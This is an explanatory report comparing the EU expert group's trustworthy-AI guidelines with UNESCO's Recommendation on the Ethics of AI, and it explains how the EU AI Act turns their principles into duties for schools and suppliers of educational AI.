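# Responsible AI principles in education: what the EU and UNESCO frameworks require of schools

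## Two sets of principles for AI, one from the EU and one from UNESCO

Responsible AI principles are broad statements of how people and organisations should build and use artificial intelligence (AI), for example by protecting privacy, treating people fairly and keeping a human in charge. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many sets of them, and two are particularly relevant to education. One comes from an expert group that the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, set up in 2018. The other comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, whose member states adopted it in November 2021. Neither set is legally binding.

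Schools and universities use AI to sort admission applications, mark work, tutor students and monitor them during online exams. Pupils and teachers also use general chatbots, with or without the school's approval.

### The EU expert group's guidelines

The European Commission appointed the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), who included academics, company staff and representatives of civil society. The group was independent, and its texts express its own opinion, not the Commission's official position. It published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. It presented the final text, known as the HLEG Guidelines, on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

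The word "trustworthy" has a definition there. A trustworthy AI system is lawful, ethical and robust, and robust covers the social setting of a system as well as its engineering. The group then spelled out the ethical part in four principles:

- Respect for human autonomy: people who deal with an AI system keep the power to decide for themselves.
- Prevention of harm: the system neither causes harm nor makes existing harm worse.
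- Fairness: benefits and costs fall justly, without unfair bias, and people can contest a decision.
- Explicability: people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result.

The four principles are too broad to give developers much guidance, so the group derived seven requirements from them. Human oversight comes from respect for autonomy, technical robustness and privacy from prevention of harm, transparency from explicability, and non-discrimination and accountability from fairness. The requirement on society and the environment comes from both fairness and prevention of harm.

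The last step for the High-Level Expert Group on AI was to produce a list of questions. A trial version ran from June to December 2019, with more than 350 stakeholders taking part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group also drew on fifty long interviews with selected companies. It published the final list on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The table gives the seven requirements, with a shortened ALTAI question for each.

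| Requirement | What it covers | An ALTAI question |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People's freedom to decide, and their power to overrule the system | Do you have a procedure against over-reliance on the system? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Attacks, faults, accuracy, reliability, fallback plans | How do you handle results with a low confidence score? |
| Privacy and data governance | Lawful use of data, its quality, and access to it | Do you log access to the data? |
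| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, openness about limits | Have you told users the error rate? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, consultation | Does the system work with a screen reader? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use, jobs and skills, democracy | Could staff lose skills because of the system? |
| Accountability | Audit, risk management, redress | Can an independent third party audit the system? |

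Each organisation answers these questions about itself, and nobody outside the organisation has to read the answers. The experts did not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. They meant the list to be used flexibly and told organisations to choose the questions that suit their sector and add others.

Schools may also struggle to complete ALTAI because much of it requires knowledge of how the system was developed, including what data it was trained on and whether anyone has deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses. A school that buys a marking tool can answer such questions only if the supplier provides the information. The experts recommended a mixed team that includes developers, purchasing staff, lawyers and the people who will work with the system, but few schools have all of these people on staff.

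### UNESCO's Recommendation

Governments negotiated the UNESCO text, and the process was slower and more public than the EU's. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked for a draft. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all UNESCO regions. They wrote a first version online in six weeks, opened it to worldwide consultation over the summer and sent a revised draft to governments in September.

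Forty-eight member states sent comments. Delegates from 102 states then met online in April 2021, and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that this first session covered only a very small part of the text. Working meetings in June covered most of the rest and went through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in more than forty hours over twelve days.

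Some of those amendments changed what a student can later appeal to. Delegates disagreed over which entitlements to call rights, since some states wanted to keep to the list in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They kept privacy as a right but dropped the word "right" from the passages on access to information and on telling people about algorithmic processing. The adopted text instead says that people "should be fully informed" when AI plays a part in a decision about them.

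Russia and Iran asked for the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation is non-binding and each country's own law still applies. Its non-binding status probably helped the text pass, since strong wording is easier to agree on when nobody can enforce it. It also left each state to turn the wording into duties.

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, according to the adopting clause in the printed text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), a report by a campaign group on automated decisions, gives the same date. UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence* gives 24 November, the closing day of the session, but the date in the adopting clause is the better one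 to use.

Member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", by passing laws or by other means. Its main body has three levels. At the top stand four values: human rights, freedoms and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The drafters treated values as motivating ideals. Beneath them come ten principles, which they meant to be concrete enough for policy:

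1. Proportionality and do no harm: use AI only as far as a legitimate aim needs it, with a method that has sound science behind it.
2. Safety and security: prevent unwanted harm and close off weaknesses that attackers could use.
3. Fairness and non-discrimination: spread the benefits, avoid biased results and offer a remedy to people who suffer from them.
4. Sustainability: keep assessing the effects on people, culture, the economy and the environment.
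5. Right to privacy, and data protection: guard personal data from collection to deletion.
6. Human oversight and determination: make sure that a person or a legal body always carries the responsibility.
7. Transparency and explainability: tell people when AI informs a decision, and let them ask for the reasons.
8. Responsibility and accountability: provide for audits, impact assessments and the protection of whistle-blowers.
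9. Awareness and literacy: teach the public about AI and the value of data.
10. Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration: involve the people concerned, and adjust as the technology changes.

The third level sets out actions for governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

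### From a principle to something a school can check

A principle sets a general aim without specifying how far to pursue it or who is responsible for doing so. It can also give way to another principle. For example, full openness about an exam-monitoring system might expose other students' data. The UNESCO Recommendation allows for such tensions, and decision-makers have to weigh the principles in context, within the limits of human rights law. Two reasonable people can weigh them differently without either breaking a rule.

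An operational requirement is a duty specific enough to check who had to do what, by when, and whether they did it. The seven "requirements" of the HLEG Guidelines mostly do not meet this definition. "Privacy and data governance", for example, has no deadline and no one assigned to carry it out.

Suppose a secondary school wants to buy a tutoring app for mathematics, and its policy commits it to "protect pupils' privacy". As it stands, the sentence is safe from ever being broken in a way that anyone could prove. It becomes checkable once the school settles four things:

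- A named person: the deputy head answers for the app.
- A document: she writes down which data the app collects, why the school needs them, who can see them and what could go wrong.
- A deadline: she signs the document before the first pupil logs in.
- A test: once a term she goes through the access log and confirms that everyone on it teaches one of the pupils concerned.

In ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked about impact assessments, limits on access and logs of who opened the data. The school adds the name of the person responsible for each task and the date it is due. Otherwise, colleagues can each assume that someone else has done it, and the impact assessment tends to arrive after the contract is signed, when its findings can no longer stop the purchase.

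A school can pass the test and still protect privacy poorly. An access log shows who looked at the records, but not whether the app needed pupils' dates of birth. The principle is still useful because a parent can appeal to it when the school has chosen the wrong checks.

Some principles are also harder to turn into checks than privacy. ALTAI's fairness questions cover whether the organisation considered more than one definition of fairness, consulted the affected communities, and measured the result. Two schools could answer yes to every question and still settle on different definitions, so the same marking tool could count as fair in one and unfair in the other. The check therefore depends on a definition that somebody has to choose and defend.

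### Who carries the duty

European law names the parties that could hold this duty. Two of them, the provider and the deployer, come from the AI Act, the EU's binding 2024 regulation on AI, which the EU amended in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The company behind the mathematics app is the provider, and the school is the deployer. A university that builds its own exam-scoring system and runs it under its own name is both. A parent who asks a chatbot to explain fractions at home is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

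The third name, controller, comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It means the body that decides why and how to process personal data, which in education is usually the school. A school can therefore be both a deployer and a controller for the same app, with separate duties in each role.

Those duties include two kinds of written analysis with confusingly similar names. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to write one of them, a data protection impact assessment, before it starts any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

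The deployer of an AI system carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which starts from the system and its use. ALTAI had already advised doing one before answering its questions. Article 27 of the AI Act makes it a legal duty for public bodies, and for private bodies that provide public services, before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The Act permits high-risk systems only under strict conditions because of their intended use. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists four high-risk uses in schools: deciding on admission, evaluating learning, judging the right level of education for a person, and detecting forbidden behaviour in tests. Being private does not exempt a school, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* counts education among the services of a public nature.

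The deployer must describe where, for how long and how often it will use the system, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must then identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how people will oversee the system, and state what it will do if the harm occurs, including how someone can complain. Under Article 27, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a school or other deployer that has already covered a point in its data protection impact assessment can refer to that document or copy the relevant part across.

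## Where the two texts agree and where they part

A school that adopted both texts would rarely have to choose between them. Each of the seven requirements in the HLEG Guidelines has a counterpart among UNESCO's ten principles, though the names differ. For example, societal and environmental well-being in the Guidelines corresponds to sustainability in UNESCO's text. Only UNESCO's principles of proportionality, awareness and literacy, and adaptive governance have no separate requirement in the Guidelines.

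Agreement of this sort is common. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports a meta-analysis in which the seven most frequent principles of trustworthy AI matched the expert group's seven requirements. The match may not show independent agreement, because the expert group was among the first bodies to set out trustworthy AI in a formal document, and later writers could borrow from it.

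The table pairs the two texts on five concerns that schools often meet.

| Concern | HLEG Guidelines | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Requirement 3: privacy and data governance | Right to privacy, and data protection (paragraphs 32–34) |
| Security | Requirement 2: technical robustness and safety | Safety and security (paragraph 27) |
| Fairness | Requirement 5: diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination (paragraphs 28–30) |
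| Accountability | Requirement 7: accountability | Responsibility and accountability (paragraphs 42–43) |
| Reliability | Requirement 2, which has a part on reliability and reproducibility | No principle of its own; paragraph 27 comes closest |

### Whom each text addresses

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) addresses anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, including companies, researchers, public services, institutions and individuals. It adds governments because they too build and use AI. The assessment list at the end of the final text has a narrower audience, primarily developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Schools are usually deployers, so its questions apply to them directly.

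UNESCO's member states wrote the Recommendation mostly for themselves. Paragraph 4 addresses them both as users of AI and as the authorities that make rules for everyone else. It also offers ethical guidance to all "AI actors", a term that in paragraph 2 includes universities, companies and end-users. But in the policy section, many paragraphs begin with "Member States should".

If a school uses an AI tutor that stores pupils' answers, a deputy head and the supplier can use the HLEG Guidelines to ask who can see those answers. Under the UNESCO Recommendation, the ministry should act first, by passing privacy safeguards (paragraph 72) and making public authorities monitor the systems they run (paragraph 53). A head teacher will find few instructions in the Recommendation that she can carry out alone. An official drafting a law will find little help in the HLEG Guidelines, because the expert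 group put its advice on regulation in a second document.

UNESCO's Recommendation focuses on governments, and *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), which sets out a university course on the subject, criticises it for not holding industry meaningfully accountable. This is only partly right, because member states did agree to set up strong enforcement mechanisms (paragraph 55) and, where necessary, liability rules (paragraph 68). But a pupil or parent cannot use either paragraph against a company, and needs a national law for that.

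### Law, ethics and the definition of AI

The HLEG Guidelines cover ethics and robustness, two of the three parts of trustworthy AI. The expert group set aside the first part, lawfulness, and assumed that anyone following the guidelines already obeys the law. The draft stated explicitly that following them does not replace legal compliance. So a school could work through all seven requirements and still lack a legal basis for collecting its pupils' data.

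The UNESCO text separates law from ethics less neatly than the EU text because it addresses lawmakers. Under paragraph 9, governments should promote the principles by passing new laws and amending old ones where needed. Under paragraph 11, any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

The two bodies also differed on whether to define AI. The expert group published a definition in a separate paper alongside its draft. UNESCO declined to fix one, because any definition would have to change with the technology, and loosely described AI systems as ones that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". This description still covers the chatbots that pupils began to use a year after the Recommendation. It helps less when a supplier insists that its product is only a statistical formula, because it gives the school no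 firm test for settling the argument.

Published comparisons sometimes get the scope wrong. *What is Ethical* (2025), a framework for AI in higher education, presents the HLEG Guidelines as requirements for high-risk systems and warns that high compliance costs are a challenge for smaller institutions. Both points fit the AI Act much better. The HLEG Guidelines cover AI applications in general and are voluntary, so a small college does not have to spend anything on compliance.

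Education is one of the domains to which UNESCO gives special attention (paragraph 3), while the HLEG Guidelines apply across all sectors. But UNESCO does not mention education in paragraph 62, which says states should have oversight authorities monitor AI uses that closely affect human rights. Its examples are law enforcement, welfare, employment, the media, health care and the courts. The list is open, so a ministry could add admissions or exam marking, but it would have to justify the addition itself. EU lawmakers later put four uses in education on the AI Act's high-risk list.

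### Reliability

The expert group's second requirement, technical robustness and safety, has four parts: resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. The last two are easy to confuse. Essay-marking software is accurate if its marks are correct, which in practice means they agree with those of good examiners. It is reliable if it works properly on many kinds of essay by many kinds of pupil, and reproducible if it gives the same essay the same mark each time.

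The EU text has included reliability since its 2018 draft, which gave trustworthy AI only two components. One was that a system should be "technically robust and reliable". The draft listed robustness and safety separately among its ten requirements, and the group later merged the two.

UNESCO's principle of safety and security (paragraph 27) covers harm and attacks but does not require accuracy. Software that marks essays almost at random therefore conflicts with it only if a wrong mark counts as a harm. That is a sensible reading, but a parent would have to argue for it.

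Other paragraphs fill part of the gap:

- Paragraph 26 requires that an AI method have rigorous scientific foundations.
- Paragraph 51 calls for broad testing, before release, of systems that may threaten human rights.
- Paragraph 56 suggests certification, with regular monitoring of a system's robustness.
- Paragraph 64 asks for international standards with measurable levels of safety.

The first is the most useful to a school, because a buyer can ask the supplier for the studies behind the product. None of the four mentions an error rate, which a teacher needs to know before deciding whether to trust a mark.

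### What only one of the texts contains

UNESCO's most practical addition is proportionality. Paragraph 26 requires a justification for choosing AI, and under paragraph 57 public authorities should begin their assessments with whether AI is appropriate at all. The HLEG Guidelines mention proportion between means and ends under their principle of fairness, but their seven requirements mostly concern systems that somebody has already decided to build or use. A school considering software to predict which pupils will drop out would check the predictions for bias under the HLEG Guidelines, whereas the UNESCO Recommendation would lead it to consider first whether a form tutor who knows the pupils could do the job.

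UNESCO's principle of awareness and literacy (paragraphs 44 and 45) covers the public, including pupils who never use a particular AI system. The expert group's draft also addresses training, but for the managers, developers, users and employers who deal with AI. UNESCO's principle of adaptive governance (paragraphs 46 and 47) lists groups for children and young people among those who should take part. Under it, states may also regulate data generated in or passing through their territory, which matters when a school's supplier keeps pupils' records abroad.

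The two texts also differ in policy areas such as gender. *The Gender Code* (2025) compares international texts on AI and concludes that UNESCO puts gender at the forefront, unlike the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the G20 group of large economies. Paragraphs 87 to 92 of UNESCO's text cover stereotypes, the wage gap and the place of women and girls in AI development. The EU's HLEG Guidelines deal with gender mainly as a matter of unfair bias and diverse teams. A school could use the EU text to question a careers chatbot that steers girls away from engineering, but it would need UNESCO's to find a government commitment to bring more girls into the field. UNESCO also has policy areas on culture, which includes endangered and indigenous languages, and on education and research.

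The EU's HLEG Guidelines stand out for including a trial version of a self-assessment list, whereas UNESCO's member states only promised to develop assessment tools later (paragraph 49).

The two texts differ less on trade-offs than the EU text's reputation for facing them suggests, since UNESCO's text also allows for tensions (paragraphs 11 and 38). The expert group's draft mentioned a clash between correcting bias and protecting privacy. To find out whether a marking tool treats the children of immigrants unfairly, a school needs to know which children those are, and a strict privacy policy would stop it from collecting that information. UNESCO's text applies a legal test, under which a limit on privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The expert group offers something more like a procedure, in which the organisation reasons openly about the trade-off, records it, and holds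 a decision-maker responsible for it. The two approaches are compatible, and a careful school would use both.

### The dispute over red lines

A red line, in this debate, is a use of AI that nobody may pursue, whatever the benefits. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, says the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define such limits. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, reports that the two held several workshops. Their proposals included bans on research into autonomous weapons, on scoring citizens, on automatically identifying people by their faces, and on AI systems that operate in disguise.

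Industry members of the group then pushed to have the term deleted. The final version replaces "red lines" and "non-negotiable" with "critical concerns" and "tensions". Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including lobby associations, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC blamed the deletion on the head of Digitaleurope, a technology industry lobby association. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

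This account comes from members who lost the argument, so it warrants some caution. But the public record supports them on one point. The December 2018 draft already advised readers to watch for "areas of critical concern", so the milder wording cannot have been a response to the public consultation that followed.

The two texts differ on social scoring in substance as well as tone. The HLEG Guidelines accept the scoring of citizens if there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. They name school systems and e-learning as places where narrower kinds of scoring already happen, and recommend openness about how the scoring works. Paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The Recommendation is not binding, but it makes no exception for scoring that has a good justification.

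The group kept a passage under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other interests. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. Metzinger therefore went a little too far when he complained that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". But the group did remove its list of specific prohibited uses, which a school could have applied far more easily than an appeal to dignity.

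In his newspaper commentary, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), a researcher who had worked with him on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment. Their larger charge was that companies engage in "ethics washing", keeping an ethical debate going to put off regulation.

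The usual reply is that regulation came anyway. Metzinger had expected that only the next European Commission could draw convincing red lines, and the campaign group Access Now urged it to do so. The AI Act of 2024 lists prohibited practices. The lawyer Marc Rotenberg, in the abstract of a November 2025 talk at TU Wien, counted the Act among the frameworks that turn such concerns into concrete prohibitions, and noted that UNESCO had called for bans on social scoring and mass surveillance.

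The reply holds only in part when compared with the proposals that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up. The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. It addresses hidden AI by requiring that people be informed, which is weaker than a ban, and it does not cover military systems. It does forbid most emotion recognition in schools, a ban that was not among the proposals Klöver and Fanta reported.

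The one piece of direct evidence on whether the ethics debate delayed the law comes from Klöver and Fanta, who report that the expert group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear that the ethics text would not be ready in time. This shows a delay of months, but not whether the Act would have come sooner, or at all, if the group had never written its guidelines.

### Legal force and reach

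Neither text is binding, but they have gained influence by different routes. The HLEG Guidelines gained theirs through EU law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes them as the backbone of the AI Act's approach to trustworthiness and traces them in three of the Act's recitals. Under recital 7, the Act should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 goes through the seven requirements, and recital 165 encourages companies to voluntarily adopt further requirements inspired by the guidelines. Recitals explain why lawmakers passed a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties on their own, so a parent could not win a case on recital 27 alone.

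UNESCO's text has the wider geographic reach. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) expects it to influence many countries outside Europe and North America, and cites the Santiago Declaration, in which Latin American and Caribbean countries aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles. For a ministry in such a region, the Recommendation has an advantage over the HLEG Guidelines because the ministry's own government took part in adopting it.

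The United States is the large exception. It was not a UNESCO member in 2021, whereas China was (Kaushik, *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, 2021). It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave for a third time (Brookings, *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*, 2025). It remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 (Axios, *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes*, 2025). The withdrawal does not change American schools' legal protection, because the Recommendation is not a source of any. However, many companies that sell AI to schools elsewhere have a home government outside the agreement.

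### Whether principles change anything

The best-known objection to relying on principles predates UNESCO's text. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) observed that AI ethics had settled on principles much like the four classic ones of medical ethics, and his examples included the expert group's four, from autonomy to explicability. He argued that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

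Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI developers owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a shared professional history, and it wrote much of its ethics in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history.

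Mittelstadt's third point is that AI development has no proven equivalent of the ethics committees, licensing bodies and codes that turn medicine's principles into daily practice, and which medicine has tested and revised over a long time. He adds that people who agree on a principle do not necessarily agree on the rules they derive from it, so each rule needs its own defence. He suspects that vague words such as "fairness" and "dignity" mainly hide disagreement. His fourth point is that AI development lacks strong legal and professional accountability. Medical regulators can sanction a negligent doctor, but no comparable body oversees AI developers.

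UNESCO's text can also be criticised as vague. Kaushik pointed out that paragraph 52, under which states and businesses should take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems, needs guidance on what that phrase means. The vagueness is harder to defend because the phrase appears in one of the policy areas, which are meant to turn the principles into action (paragraph 48).

The HLEG Guidelines are easier to defend on method. Even Klöver and Fanta, who harshly criticized the text's politics, found it remarkably concrete compared with earlier voluntary codes, and its assessment list attempts the translation of principles into practice that Mittelstadt found lacking. The list is still unproven, since the 2019 pilot gathered feedback on its questions but did not check whether the systems became fairer or safer.

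Mittelstadt's objection also applies more strongly to the companies that supply schools than to the schools themselves. Teachers have training and professional rules, and are expected to put pupils' interests first, so they are used to acting on principles such as fairness. Mittelstadt acknowledges that a commitment to public service may be implicit in public institutions.

He also wrote that if a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties grew out of AI ethics, the approach through principles "could be deemed successful". Defenders of that approach can now point to the AI Act, which refers to the HLEG Guidelines in its recitals. The Act supplies much of the missing legal accountability, since authorities can check on providers and deployers and fine them. It does not create a fiduciary duty. A company that sells a tutoring app to a school must meet the Act's requirements for that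 app, but it has no general obligation to put the pupil's interests ahead of its own.

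## How EU law turns the principles into duties for schools and suppliers

Most duties under the AI Act depend on a system's purpose. A school that uses AI to mark final exams will have many duties, and the software's supplier will have more. A school that uses the mathematics tutoring app from the earlier example will have very few, because the European Commission does not regard ordinary tutoring as high-risk. Most of the duties for exam marking start on 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

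### The seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15

Articles 9 to 15 set the technical requirements that a provider must meet before it puts a high-risk system on the market. The table matches these requirements with the HLEG Guidelines, using a company that sells essay-marking software as an example.

| HLEG requirement | AI Act | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Build the software so that a teacher can understand its limits, overrule a mark and stop it |
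| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Manage the risks for as long as the software is in use, state its accuracy and protect it against attacks |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Train and test it on relevant, representative essays (privacy itself stays with the GDPR) |
| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 | Make the software log events automatically, and supply instructions that a school can understand |
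| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 | Examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and correct it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of the seven | Nothing compulsory |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11 and 12 | Keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect |

Some of these articles go well beyond the voluntary text. ALTAI asks organisations whether they have told users the error rate. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use, so a school can compare products before it buys. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum, so a marking tool that often disagrees with examiners could be lawful if its provider can justify the figure.

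Article 10 of the AI Act turns the fairness principle into a legal duty for providers to look for bias, but the Act does not choose between competing definitions of bias. ALTAI left that choice to each organisation. Now the provider and the people who write technical standards mostly make it, and a head teacher may never learn that there was a choice.

These articles also lack an equivalent of UNESCO's principle of proportionality. A provider can satisfy all seven without anyone asking whether the school needs AI for the task. That question comes up mainly in the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the older law.

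For most high-risk software in education, the provider itself carries out the check required before sale, called a conformity assessment. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk systems that may need an outside assessor. Small and medium-sized providers can also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies. So a school that buys from a start-up may be relying on a fairly short file that the start-up wrote and checked itself.

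### Using sensitive data to find bias

The GDPR normally forbids schools and suppliers from processing data on ethnic origin, which is one reason correcting bias can conflict with protecting privacy. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such data to find and correct bias. In 2026 the European Union moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers as well as providers, whether or not the system is high-risk. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers can also cause bias by how they use a system.

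A school can therefore test for itself whether a marking tool disadvantages a group of pupils, under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The school limits any reuse of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
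- Its GDPR records explain why it needed them.

The ban on passing the data on creates a practical problem, because the supplier is usually the only party able to correct the software, and on a plain reading the school cannot send it the pupils' ethnic data. The school would have to make the comparison itself and report only the result. Many schools also have too few pupils in each group to tell bias from chance, so an exam board or ministry is better placed to run such a test. Article 4a permits these tests but does not require deployers such as schools to run them.

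### What a school must do as deployer

Article 26 sets out the duties of anyone who uses a high-risk system. For a school, in the wording reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page of the Commission's information site on the Act, they come down to these:

- Follow the provider's instructions for use.
- Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and support them.
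- Feed in relevant and representative data, as far as the school controls the data.
- Monitor the system. If it may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, stop using it and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.
- Keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as the school controls them.
- Warn teachers and their representatives before using such a system on staff.
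- Tell pupils when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.
- If the school is a public authority, register its use of the system, and refuse any system that is missing from the EU database.

Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. An inspector can ask to see a log from five months ago, but it is harder to tell whether a teacher has real authority over the software. A teacher who has to approve 150 machine-marked scripts in an afternoon is allowed to overrule every mark but will probably overrule almost none. The duty to inform pupils has no deadline, so a school that tells them after the exam could claim to have complied, though a careful school would announce the system with the exam timetable.

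Article 27 adds the fundamental rights impact assessment. The school has to send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act. In similar cases it can rely on an assessment that it or the provider has already made. This will save small schools a lot of work, but it also allows a school to use a supplier's standard text without considering its own pupils. The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for AI, has to produce a questionnaire for these assessments.

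Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI. If a university rejects an applicant on the basis of a high-risk system's output, and she believes that the rejection harmed her fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She asks the university, not the software company, so the university needs to understand the product well enough to answer. The article does not entitle her to a new decision. The explanation would mostly help her argue an appeal under the university's own rules or national law.

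The provider is responsible for the system's design, the quality of the training data, the technical documentation and the conformity assessment, but the school must supervise the system's use, because only the school knows who reads the output and what they do with it. The school must also follow the provider's instructions for use and needs them for its data protection impact assessment, so it would do well to ask for them before signing a contract.

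### What remains of the duty to train staff

Article 4 sets one of the few duties that cover AI of every risk level, including a chatbot that a teacher uses to plan lessons. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence adds that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

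The European Union said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and burdened smaller companies most. It made the Commission and member states responsible for helping, partly through practical examples that the Commission must publish.

The remaining duty is to make an effort, so a school that has never offered its staff any training or guidance on AI still breaches it. A school that sends round a short video may well comply, though the measures must take account of what staff already know, how they will use the system and which pupils it affects. An authority can check that training took place, but the school does not have to show that anyone learned from it. The duty covers pupils only if they operate a system on the school's behalf. UNESCO's principle of awareness and literacy is broader in this respect but is not binding.

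### The four high-risk uses in education

Articles 26, 27 and 86 matter to a school only if its software is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret them with dozens of examples. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

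The category covers public and private institutions, from nurseries to adult education, online or in person. The table shows how the draft classifies typical products.

| Use in Annex III | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment | Scoring university applications; assigning children to schools; deciding who is eligible for a scholarship | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
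| Evaluating learning outcomes | Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | Tutoring, adaptive exercises, learning analytics |
| Level of education | Placing new students in beginner or advanced classes; classifying pupils with special educational needs | Course suggestions that only the student sees |
| Monitoring tests | Watching candidates through face recognition, keystrokes or their screens | Plagiarism checks on homework |

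Software that ranks applicants is high-risk under the Act even if an admissions officer makes every final decision, because the classification depends on what the provider intended the system to do. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems, so a supplier cannot avoid the classification by adding it.

Whether an admissions or placement tool is high-risk depends on who uses its output. A site that suggests degree courses to a sixth-former is not high-risk, since it only informs her own choice, but a similar program that a college uses to decide which class to put her in is. The draft applies the same distinction to two tools for pupils with dyslexia. An assistant that reads texts aloud and adjusts the font is not high-risk, while a classifier that recommends a special education programme is.

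The European Commission applies the rules on marking only to summative assessment, which includes mid-year marks if they count towards the final grade. It excludes formative feedback because this supports learning and does not decide a student's educational path. It also excludes language apps that students choose for themselves, unless they lead to a recognised certificate.

Classroom software does not always fit this division. The draft describes a learning assistant that gives pupils feedback and produces a report with grades at the end of each unit. It mainly supports formative assessment, but the Commission classifies it as high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports when deciding on final grades. Many learning analytics products produce reports that could be used in the same way, so a school needs to know how its teachers use them.

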